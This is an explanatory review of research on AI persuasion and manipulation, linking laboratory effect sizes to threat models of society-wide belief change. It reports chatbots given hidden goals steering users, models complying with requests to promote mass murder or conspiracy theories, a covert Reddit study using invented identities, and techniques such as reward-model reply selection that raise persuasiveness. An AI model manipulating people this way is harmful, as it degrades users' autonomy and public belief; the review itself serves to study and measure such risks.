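# From laboratory measures of AI manipulation to society-wide belief change: how threat models bridge the gap

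## What is the gap between laboratory manipulation and society-wide belief change?

Chatbots can change what people say they believe, and a growing body of research measures by how much. In the usual experiment, a paid volunteer rates an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, talks for about ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue one side, and then rates the opinion again. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes what is probably the largest public study of this kind, by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Across more than 42,000 participants, attitudes moved by around 10 points on average compared with a control group. Simon likens this to someone mildly opposed to beer who, after a chat with the barman, feels lukewarm about it and still prefers wine.

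AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the model abilities that developers consider dangerous, deal with harm on another scale. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, possibly causing severe harm. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the company's experiments on this risk and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

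The volunteer who moved 10 points may drift back within a week, may never act on the new opinion, and might not have started the conversation without payment. Observers disagree about the result's external validity, which is how far it holds for other people, settings and times. Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. Linch (2026) is less categorical in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch's best guess is that current AI's overall persuasive ability falls between that of an average person and an average professional, even though AI beats experts at narrow tasks in experiments.

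### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through irresistible incentives, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Persuasion in this sense is morally neutral and includes both manipulation and rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.

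By their definition, an AI system's output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, if it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if it is likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. Manipulation does not require falsehood, however, since someone can also play on another person's emotions to get them to do something.

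None of the three conditions requires intent, so the definition covers a chatbot that nobody designed to manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier work but describes manipulation as "deliberately" getting round a person's capacity to reason. This difference determines whether gradual, unplanned influence on ordinary users counts as manipulation.

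Both papers separate process harm, the wrong done by manipulating someone at all, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the attempt works. Honest persuasion does no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who is persuaded by sound arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Accurate but incomplete arguments could harm a society in a similar way.

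Manipulation can change a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a vaccine is safe. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as a tax. Behaviour is what the person does. Most experiments ask people to report their beliefs and attitudes, so they measure what people say, and researchers have to test separately whether their behaviour changes too.

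### Why experiments on honest persuasion count as evidence

Much of the evidence comes from chatbots that argued with facts, or with a mixture of facts and pressure, partly for ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues rule out inducing real harm in experiments with human participants, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists ethical concerns as an obstacle to testing manipulation in realistic settings. Factual persuasion and manipulation are also hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session. Akbulut and colleagues study manipulation but call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because they cannot tell which part of a conversation changed a participant's mind.

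Some findings suggest that the substitution is reasonable. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told chatbots to argue for or against conspiracy theories and found no consistent advantage for truth. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a chatbot given only a hidden goal did nearly as well as one given explicit psychological strategies.

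*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) goes further and treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on an AI's persuasive power. Binder argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to show them truthfully that an action serves their interests. A capable AI could search for actions that benefit both the user and whoever deploys the AI, and the option of using tricks as well could only increase its power. This argument depends on there being a good honest case, so it fails when the persuader wants people to believe something false. When Costello and colleagues told a model to provide only accurate information, it lost most of its power to promote conspiracies. An experiment on a tax policy with respectable arguments on both sides is therefore a better guide to political steering than to the spread of a dangerous falsehood.

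### Units of measurement

Researchers report effects in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives enough detail to convert between units. Some participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

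- On a five-point scale of agreement, these participants moved 0.49 points towards the side that the chatbot argued.
- The effect was 0.36 standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely answers spread, and dividing 0.49 by 0.36 implies an SD of about 1.4 points.
- The researchers then treated one of their questions as an imaginary ballot, with support as a yes vote and neutral or opposed answers as a no. The shift came to 21 percentage points.

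The last two figures can't be converted into each other at a fixed rate, because percentage points count only the people whose vote changes. Moving from "neutral" to "agree" and moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" are both shifts of one scale point, but only the first changes a vote. An effect of 0.36 SD will therefore change many votes on an issue where people cluster near the middle, and far fewer where most hold firm views.

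Effect sizes in standard deviations can also mislead, because researchers can divide by different spreads. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot with a hidden objective. Those who saw on-screen disclosures of its manipulation moved 3.3 points towards that objective on a 0 to 100 scale, while the other group moved 15.3. The difference is 12 points, which is a 78% reduction, or about half a standard deviation if one divides by the spread of the shifts (22.6 points in one group and 25.0 in the other). Dividing by the spread of the opinions could give another figure.

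Odds ratios need the most care. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. In the public policy experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, 409 people who read one-sided information cards agreed to sign a petition and 809 did not, which gives odds of 0.51. Among people who talked to a chatbot with a covert goal, 462 agreed and 730 did not, which gives odds of 0.63. The odds ratio is therefore about 1.25. The share who agreed to sign was 34% in the first group and 39% in the second, a difference of 5 percentage points. For donations the odds ratio was also 1.25, but the shares were only 12% and just under 15%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

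The base rate, meaning the share of people who would have acted anyway, accounts for the difference. An odds ratio alone is not enough to judge whether an effect is worrying, because the number of extra people who act also depends on the base rate and on how many people are exposed. For an act that one person in 1,000 would commit anyway, an odds ratio of 1.25 adds about one more person in 4,000. If 100 million people had the conversation, about 25,000 more of them would commit the act.

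### The steps from a chat to a social harm

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and how likely and how bad each step is. Engineers use threat models in computer security, where the steps might be stealing a password and exploiting an unpatched server. In AI persuasion, the steps depend on how people respond, and most experiments cover only some of them.

| Step | What has to happen | What a typical experiment does |
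|---|---|---|
| Access | Someone with a motive controls a capable model, or a popular model leans one way by itself | Researchers supply the model and its instructions |
| Exposure | People meet the persuasive content | Payment secures it |
| Engagement | They stay with it long enough to take it in | Researchers set a minimum length |
| Change | Their belief or attitude moves | Researchers measure it directly |
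| Persistence | The movement lasts until it matters, for example until polling day | Some researchers ask again weeks later |
| Action | People do something they would not otherwise have done | Petitions and small donations stand in for it |
| Spread | They pass the belief to others who never used the chatbot | Few researchers test it |
| Counter-influence | Rival campaigns, news, friends and corrections fail to undo the change | Mostly absent |
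| Harm | The resulting actions do serious damage | Ethics rules it out |

The simplest threat model keeps only two of these steps. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues treat real-world political persuasion as a product of exposure to a message and its effect on those exposed. They judged the threat to democracies limited at the time, mainly because it was hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Velez and colleagues similarly distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and point out that a survey experiment guarantees that participants receive the message.

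The later steps have received less attention. On action, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for a charity, though Linch notes that the donations were fractions of a pound. Costello and colleagues have some evidence on the next two steps. Participants whom a chatbot had persuaded of a conspiracy theory hardly changed what they wrote in mock social media posts, and later corrections reversed the change in belief.

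Reports sometimes skip the steps between laboratory results and society-wide belief change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that six models succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time in a test of reversing opinions, and treats high rates of this kind as a substantial risk of "societal-level manipulation". Its definition of persuasion includes shifts in the opinions of other AI models as well as of people. Even a perfect score on such a test would not measure exposure, persistence or any later step.

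### Three kinds of threat

Chen, Kalla and Quan Le stress in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that persuasion is a normal part of democratic life. They see it as dangerous under particular conditions, such as foreign interference or the manipulation of vulnerable people. A threat model has to specify such conditions, and the steps that matter most differ from one threat to another.

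The most familiar threat is an actor who misuses a model on many people at once, such as a political campaign, a foreign government, or a company that steers the users of its own chatbot. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This threat depends almost entirely on reach, because a small effect per person can be enough if the audience is large and people's beliefs shift in the same direction. But an actor who pushes hard enough to be effective also becomes easier to notice.

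Pressure on a few powerful people is a different problem from mass persuasion. The target might be a minister, a chief executive or an engineer who controls an important computer system, and the persuader might be a person with an AI tool or the AI itself. Tadepalli describes the second case, in which an AI that cannot yet do much in the world by itself talks people into doing things for it. Mass exposure and spread hardly matter here, and the average shift among paid volunteers is a poor guide to the risk, which depends on the chance that at least one target gives way. If each of 20 people had an independent 5% chance of giving way, the chance that at least one would is 64%. But people in such positions usually have colleagues, advisers and procedures around them, which no chat experiment reproduces.

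Influence can also build up among ordinary users without anyone intending it. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long use allows persuasion in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. For example, an assistant might learn that a user doubts that humans cause climate change, and then show that user fewer opposing views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research interest shifting from misleading content broadcast at scale to emotional exploitation and sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. It put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week, up from 200 million a year earlier. Access and exposure are no obstacle at that scale, but the influence is hard to detect because there is no culprit to look for and there are hardly any unexposed people to compare users with.

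### How errors combine

An estimate of large-scale harm multiplies the steps together, so their errors multiply too. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users, 2% of them ever discuss a given topic with it, 5% of those change their minds, 40% of the changes last, and 10% of the people with a lasting change act on it. That leaves 4,000 people who act. If all four percentages are really twice as high, the number is 64,000, and if they are all half as high, it is 250. An error of a factor of two is plausible for any single step, but here the high and low estimates differ by a factor of 256. In a close election, 64,000 people could decide the outcome, but 250 almost certainly would not.

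Laboratory experiments can overstate or understate how much AI would change beliefs in society. They can overstate it because they provide the chatbot with an attentive listener, and Simon considers attention the hard part of persuasion outside the laboratory. They can understate it because participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas Velez and colleagues observe that people return for weeks to an assistant that they know and that remembers them. Ethical limits also reduce the effects that experiments measure. Linch points to a covert experiment on Reddit in which an AI model invented identities, including that of a rape victim, and appeared to change more minds than its scores in a company's own tests would have suggested. Linch calls the study unethical and, for that reason, closer to what a malicious actor would do.

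Multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, and often they are not. Velez and colleagues expect the people who bring up politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change. If so, multiplying average exposure by average effect would overstate the total. With companion chatbots, the same calculation could understate the total if lonely or distressed people both spend the most time talking to them and are the most easily influenced.

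## How do researchers measure manipulation in an experiment?

Experiments measure belief change more directly than any other step between a chat and a social harm. The result still depends on how researchers instruct the chatbot, what the comparison group does instead of chatting, and how large a shift counts as a change of mind. In work from Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues describe these choices in unusual detail.

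Researchers measure efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after an interaction, compared with a control group. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Researchers use efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm and propensity as a proxy for process harm.

### Nine studies with one design

The team ran a study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants came from websites where people do small tasks for pay, and the chatbot was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Everyone went through the same sequence:

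1. Participants state a position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they say how far they support a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. In finance, they divide an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they choose between two food supplements, one of which works better but carries more risk.
2. About a third of them, the control group, turn over six information cards that favour one side. The others discuss the topic with the chatbot for at least five exchanges, and the chatbot also argues for one side.
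3. They state their position again.
4. They get two chances to act on it, one of which costs money.
5. They watch a video that explains the deception and take a compulsory quiz on it.

In half of the chatbot conversations, the researchers used what they call explicit steering, giving the model a covert goal and telling it to use particular manipulative techniques. Under non-explicit steering, they gave the model a covert goal without instructing it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

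The team counts changes of belief in two ways. A belief flip means that someone who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards crossed the midpoint of the scale. Belief strengthening means that someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A person who starts at 60 has to reach 80, and a person who starts at 90 has to reach 95. These yes-or-no measures are easy to compare across subjects, but they discard the size of the shift, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 5 to 45 does not.

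The opportunities to act differed by topic. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In finance, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake an extra $1 on their chosen mix of funds. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The table gives the published odds ratios and the share of eligible people who showed each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendices. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that is too large to attribute to chance.

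| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratios against the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* | 1.83 and 2.10 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* | 1.25 and 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* | 3.53 and 4.76 |
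| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* | 3.05 and 3.44 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 and 1.20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* | 1.38 and 1.52 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% | 0.73 and 1.04 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* | 0.79 and 1.42 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 and 1.07 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 and 1.16 |

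The chatbot usually beat the cards on policy and finance, and it moved beliefs much more than actions. On health it had little advantage, and under non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in caution about medical topics made it follow its script closely.

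### What the comparison group does to the result

Because the cards also contain arguments for one side, the odds ratios compare a chatbot with something like a leaflet. No group answered the questions twice with nothing in between, so the figures leave out any effect that one-sided text has by itself. Suppose 20% of people in the policy studies, an invented figure, would have changed sides without any persuasion. Compared with that baseline, the odds ratio for flips under explicit steering would be nearly 4 instead of the published 2.1.

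Whether the published figure is too low depends on the question. A campaign that already prints leaflets needs to know what a chatbot would add, so the cards are a sensible comparison. They are less suitable for estimating how much a chatbot sways people who would otherwise have read nothing.

The cards were also much more persuasive on some subjects than on others, which affects the paper's ranking of the three subjects. The researchers conclude that AI manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But under explicit steering, the chatbot strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible people in finance, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. Finance has the highest odds ratio because its cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17%. The researchers acknowledge that strong cards may partly explain the weak health results, and note that the health cards were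 focus-group reviews, which people may find more convincing than analysts' opinions. The raw percentages do not give a reliable ranking either, since they include people whose beliefs would have shifted anyway. It remains unclear how much of the finance result is due to a more persuasive chatbot and how much to less persuasive cards.

The country comparisons have a related weakness because they pool participants who used the chatbot with those who read cards. At least two countries differed on each of the 12 outcomes, and India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise tests. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These results show that people in different countries revise their answers and accept offers at different rates, but not that the chatbot's advantage over the cards varies by country.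 The differences are still a good reason not to apply British results to India without checking.

Reading cards also differs from chatting in ways unrelated to manipulation. People can ask a chatbot to explain what they don't understand, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may have helped in the finance studies. A chatbot with no hidden goal would have been a cleaner comparison. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one in a study of 233 participants, who faced imaginary decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. When the decision was about an emotional problem, such as a conflict with someone, people switched to a harmful option in 13% of cases after talking to the neutral assistant and in 42% after talking to an assistant with a hidden goal. The gap was similar for financial decisions, although the paper gives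 the neutral assistant's rate as 28% in one place and 36% in another. This design isolates the effect of the hidden goal, but the sample was small and participants had nothing at stake.

### Do manipulative techniques make a chatbot more effective?

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight techniques in the policy conversations: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, turning people against an out-group, casting doubt on the person's sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. A second language model checked each response for these techniques.

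It found at least one technique in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These are shares of responses, so the share of people who saw a manipulative response is higher. If the techniques were spread randomly across responses, 84% of people who read five responses under explicit steering would see at least one, compared with 37% under non-explicit steering. The real shares are probably lower, because a model that appeals to fear once may well do so again in the same conversation.

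The judging model was right 95% of the time on a set of unambiguous examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts who labelled a small number of difficult cases agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance, and with laypeople no more often than chance. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is wide enough that the order is probably right, but the exact rates are uncertain. The rates also depend on the user, and rose to 64.5% and 22.3% when the team replaced the human participants with a language model playing the same role.

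Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative responses about policy but made no detectable difference to any of the four policy outcomes. The researchers conclude that how often a model manipulates (propensity) does not reliably predict how well the manipulation works (efficacy), and that both need testing.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the size of the project suggests. The difference in policy flips, 49% against 46%, is compatible with a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 10 percentage points. Explicit steering also did better on three of the eight outcomes outside policy. Its clearest advantage was in health, where 55% of people flipped, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering. Nobody counted the techniques used in those conversations, so we can't tell whether the techniques caused the difference.

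People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the chatbot wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Beliefs changed more in conversations where it turned people against an out-group or cast doubt on their sources. The team revised these results after discovering an error in its data, and did not correct them for the number of relationships it tested. It also did not assign individual techniques at random. A chatbot may appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and its failure.

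Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues mentioned earlier, psychological tactics added little to the effect of a hidden goal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* applied nine existing automated measures to its transcripts, most of them designed to detect deception or manipulation. Eight had no detectable relationship with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak one. Language models did better than these measures when researchers asked them to predict the change directly.

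People's own impressions are not a reliable warning either. In the policy studies, participants rated a chatbot that argued one side between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for balance and objectivity. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, at least three-quarters of the people who interacted with a manipulative assistant called it helpful. A safety test that scans for manipulative wording can therefore identify process harm, but it would miss a chatbot that changes minds without such wording.

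### Fictitious products and real harm

The Google DeepMind studies used fictional funds, supplements and charities, largely because it would be unethical to persuade someone to put actual savings into a bad investment. The researchers also stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look up the charities, because these were invented.

Invented products also have a scientific advantage. Nobody has used them or heard about them from a friend, so a new preference must come from something in the experiment. But this limits what the results can show about familiar choices. People probably change their minds more easily about a supplement they first heard of five minutes ago than about a medicine they have taken for years, and outside a study they can search for reviews or ask a doctor. The money tasks make the choice slightly more serious, since participants believed they were giving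 up part of their bonus. Still, these tasks test whether a person will risk a few dollars after a conversation, and someone deciding about a pension has more reason to stop and check.

The measures also record influence in either direction. The chatbot argued for the steady fund in some conversations and the risky fund in others, and a move towards either counted the same. Treating the odds ratios as evidence of harm therefore requires a separate argument that the change was bad for the person.

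Akbulut and colleagues chose this low threshold deliberately. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and researchers cannot ethically expose participants to that level of harm. The team argues that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. They also concede that tests of one person talking to one chatbot only partly address the manipulation of groups or societies. The studies do not cover propaganda that people write with an AI's help, voice, video or companion chatbots.

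### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* describes an experiment closer to ordinary use. Its 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, picked a question they might ask a chatbot about their career, money, privacy, health or relationships. They discussed it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for five to ten exchanges.

Some of these chatbots had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user emotionally dependent or promoting sponsored products. Others had a prosocial one, such as encouraging the user to seek support from people or pointing out cheaper alternatives. A control group talked to GPT-4o with no hidden incentive. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional support.

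Chatbots with a harmful hidden incentive moved people about 10 points in the intended direction on a 0 to 100 scale, while those with a prosocial one moved them by roughly zero, or slightly in the opposite direction. Across all the chatbots with a hidden incentive, the average shift was 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 in the control group. Half of the people who talked to one of these chatbots moved by 2 points or less. Giving the chatbot a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances made no detectable difference.

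According to the researchers, many participants had little reason to change their minds about the prosocial statements because they already agreed with them or felt neutral about them. The results therefore don't show that chatbots are better at harming people than at helping them. A fair comparison of good and bad influence needs participants whose views start in the middle.

### Promoting and rebutting conspiracy theories

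In a study by Costello and colleagues, each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. The study had no group without persuasion, because in earlier experiments conversations about unrelated topics had barely changed people's beliefs.

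A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards at the time offered no real protection. Although the average effects in the experiment without safeguards were similar in size, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour.

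The researchers then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when rebutting them hardly changed. Part of the fall came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as without the instruction. It chose suggestive facts and left out their context, so checking each claim separately would reveal little to object to.

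Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of who changed their mind. People who trusted AI more changed their opinions more, in either direction, while frequent users changed theirs less. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

After the conversation, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot might have lied to them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the conversation. This shows that the new beliefs could be changed, but the conditions for correction were exceptionally favourable. The rebuttal came at once, answered the exact claims that the person had just read, and followed an admission of possible deception, all of which are rare in ordinary life.

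To test whether people would spread their new beliefs, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 participants to write an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 had argued for the theory, the proportion rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro produced no detectable change, although all three models had changed private beliefs substantially. People may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, an estimate that assumes everyone with a new belief will pass it on is too high.

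### Will the model try at all?

In the same experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also instructed to promote conspiracy theories, but it argued against them in most conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instructions between 88% and 97% of the time. Propensity, in the sense of how readily a model argues for something harmful, matters a great deal to efficacy, even though the rate of manipulative wording may not.

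FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests this willingness directly with the Attempt to Persuade Eval, introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). One AI model is told to persuade, a second plays the person it is talking to, and a third judges whether the first tried. The topics range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to serious crimes. No human takes part, which makes it possible to study the most extreme topics.

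The test showed that leading models at the time nearly always refused to help with a crime when someone asked directly, but many agreed to persuade another person to commit it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests to promote mass murder and human trafficking, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied with 35%.

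Small changes to the set-up altered these figures. When the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which described the exchange as research, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75%. The rate fell to about 25% when the model was set to reason at length before answering. It also rose and fell between successive releases of Gemini, so results for models from late 2025 are a poor guide to their successors.

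A model may try to manipulate people more often without being more effective at it. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which drew on the human experiments described above, acknowledged a higher propensity to manipulate than in earlier models but found no evidence of greater efficacy. Kowal and colleagues object that the estimates were very imprecise. The odds of a belief flip had more than doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they think the new model was most likely more effective, though the data could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

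Researchers cannot ethically measure how often persuasion works on the most extreme topics. Kowal and colleagues argue that even a small success rate could do serious damage when the subject is terrorism. That is plausible, since one recruit can kill many people. But the argument depends on persuasion succeeding with at least one person, and the evidence that it would comes from milder subjects such as vaccination and voting.

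### What each measure stands in for

| Measure | Stands in for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of manipulative responses | Process harm | Accurate facts that mislead, and techniques not on the list |
| Rate of attempts to persuade | Access to a model that will do harmful work | Whether a real person would be convinced |
| Belief flips, strengthening or points moved | A lasting change of mind | Everything after the end of the session |
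| Petitions, donations and stakes | Action | Decisions with serious consequences |
| Imaginary social media posts | Spread | Real audiences, and whether they believe the post |
| Correction at the end of the session | Counter-influence | Late, vague or distrusted corrections, and rival persuaders |

None of these measures captures exposure or serious harm, and participants' engagement is only partly real because they are paid. The experiments by Akbulut, Costello and their colleagues and those in *The Hidden Puppet Master* also don't show whether effects persist, because they took their final measurements in the same session as the conversation. Following up later is hard for ethical reasons. Researchers who deceive people have to tell them so before they leave, and a good explanation removes the effect that a follow-up survey would measure. Evidence on how long persuasion lasts therefore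 has to come mainly from conversations that need no such correction.

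## How large are the effects of one conversation, how long do they last, and do they change behaviour?

Most of that evidence comes from political experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They used the usual before-and-after design and covered 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

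Averaged across the versions tested, the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale compared with the control group. The shift was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position.

Much of this effect doesn't require a conversation. Some participants read a 200-word message from an AI model instead of chatting with one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points in conversation and about 6.9 points with a message, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but that study was smaller and could have missed a gap of three or four points.

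### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their instructions and their training to see what would raise the average.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
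| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Extra training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, possibly due to chance |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size but differed in their post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. The reward model was a second AI model that predicted how far each of a dozen or more possible replies would shift the participant's opinion, so that the chatbot could send the most persuasive one. The reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so safeguards on the leading commercial models would not stop a determined group with a modest budget from using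 persuasive AI.

The figure for computing power is less certain than it looks in the table. It holds among models that the researchers post-trained in the same way, but among models that companies post-trained by their own methods, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

Personal information made little difference. The models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party, but none of the methods added more than one point. A personal assistant that has read someone's messages for a year would know far more, and these experiments can't show how persuasive that would make it.

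Presenting facts persuaded people more than psychological strategies did. Models that tried to listen first and argue later, or to appeal to the participant's moral values, were less persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This fits the earlier finding that a chatbot can change minds without recognisably manipulative language.

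### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers used an AI model with web search to check more than 466,000 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. They also compared a sample of the AI model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

Accuracy fell, however, in many of the conditions that made models more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under most instructions, but 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. The average across all conversations was fewer than six checkable claims.

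The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly probably just gets more of them wrong. The conspiracy experiments described earlier came out differently, probably because few true arguments support a false theory.

Even so, a participant could come away from one of these conversations with a defensible view on rail fares or immigration but several false beliefs about the facts. Opinion scores don't measure those false beliefs, which may harm society more than the change in opinion does.

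### Voters and candidates

People may be easier to persuade about a policy they have hardly thought about than about a politician they have watched for years. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues. In one, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. In Massachusetts, where the topic was a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points.

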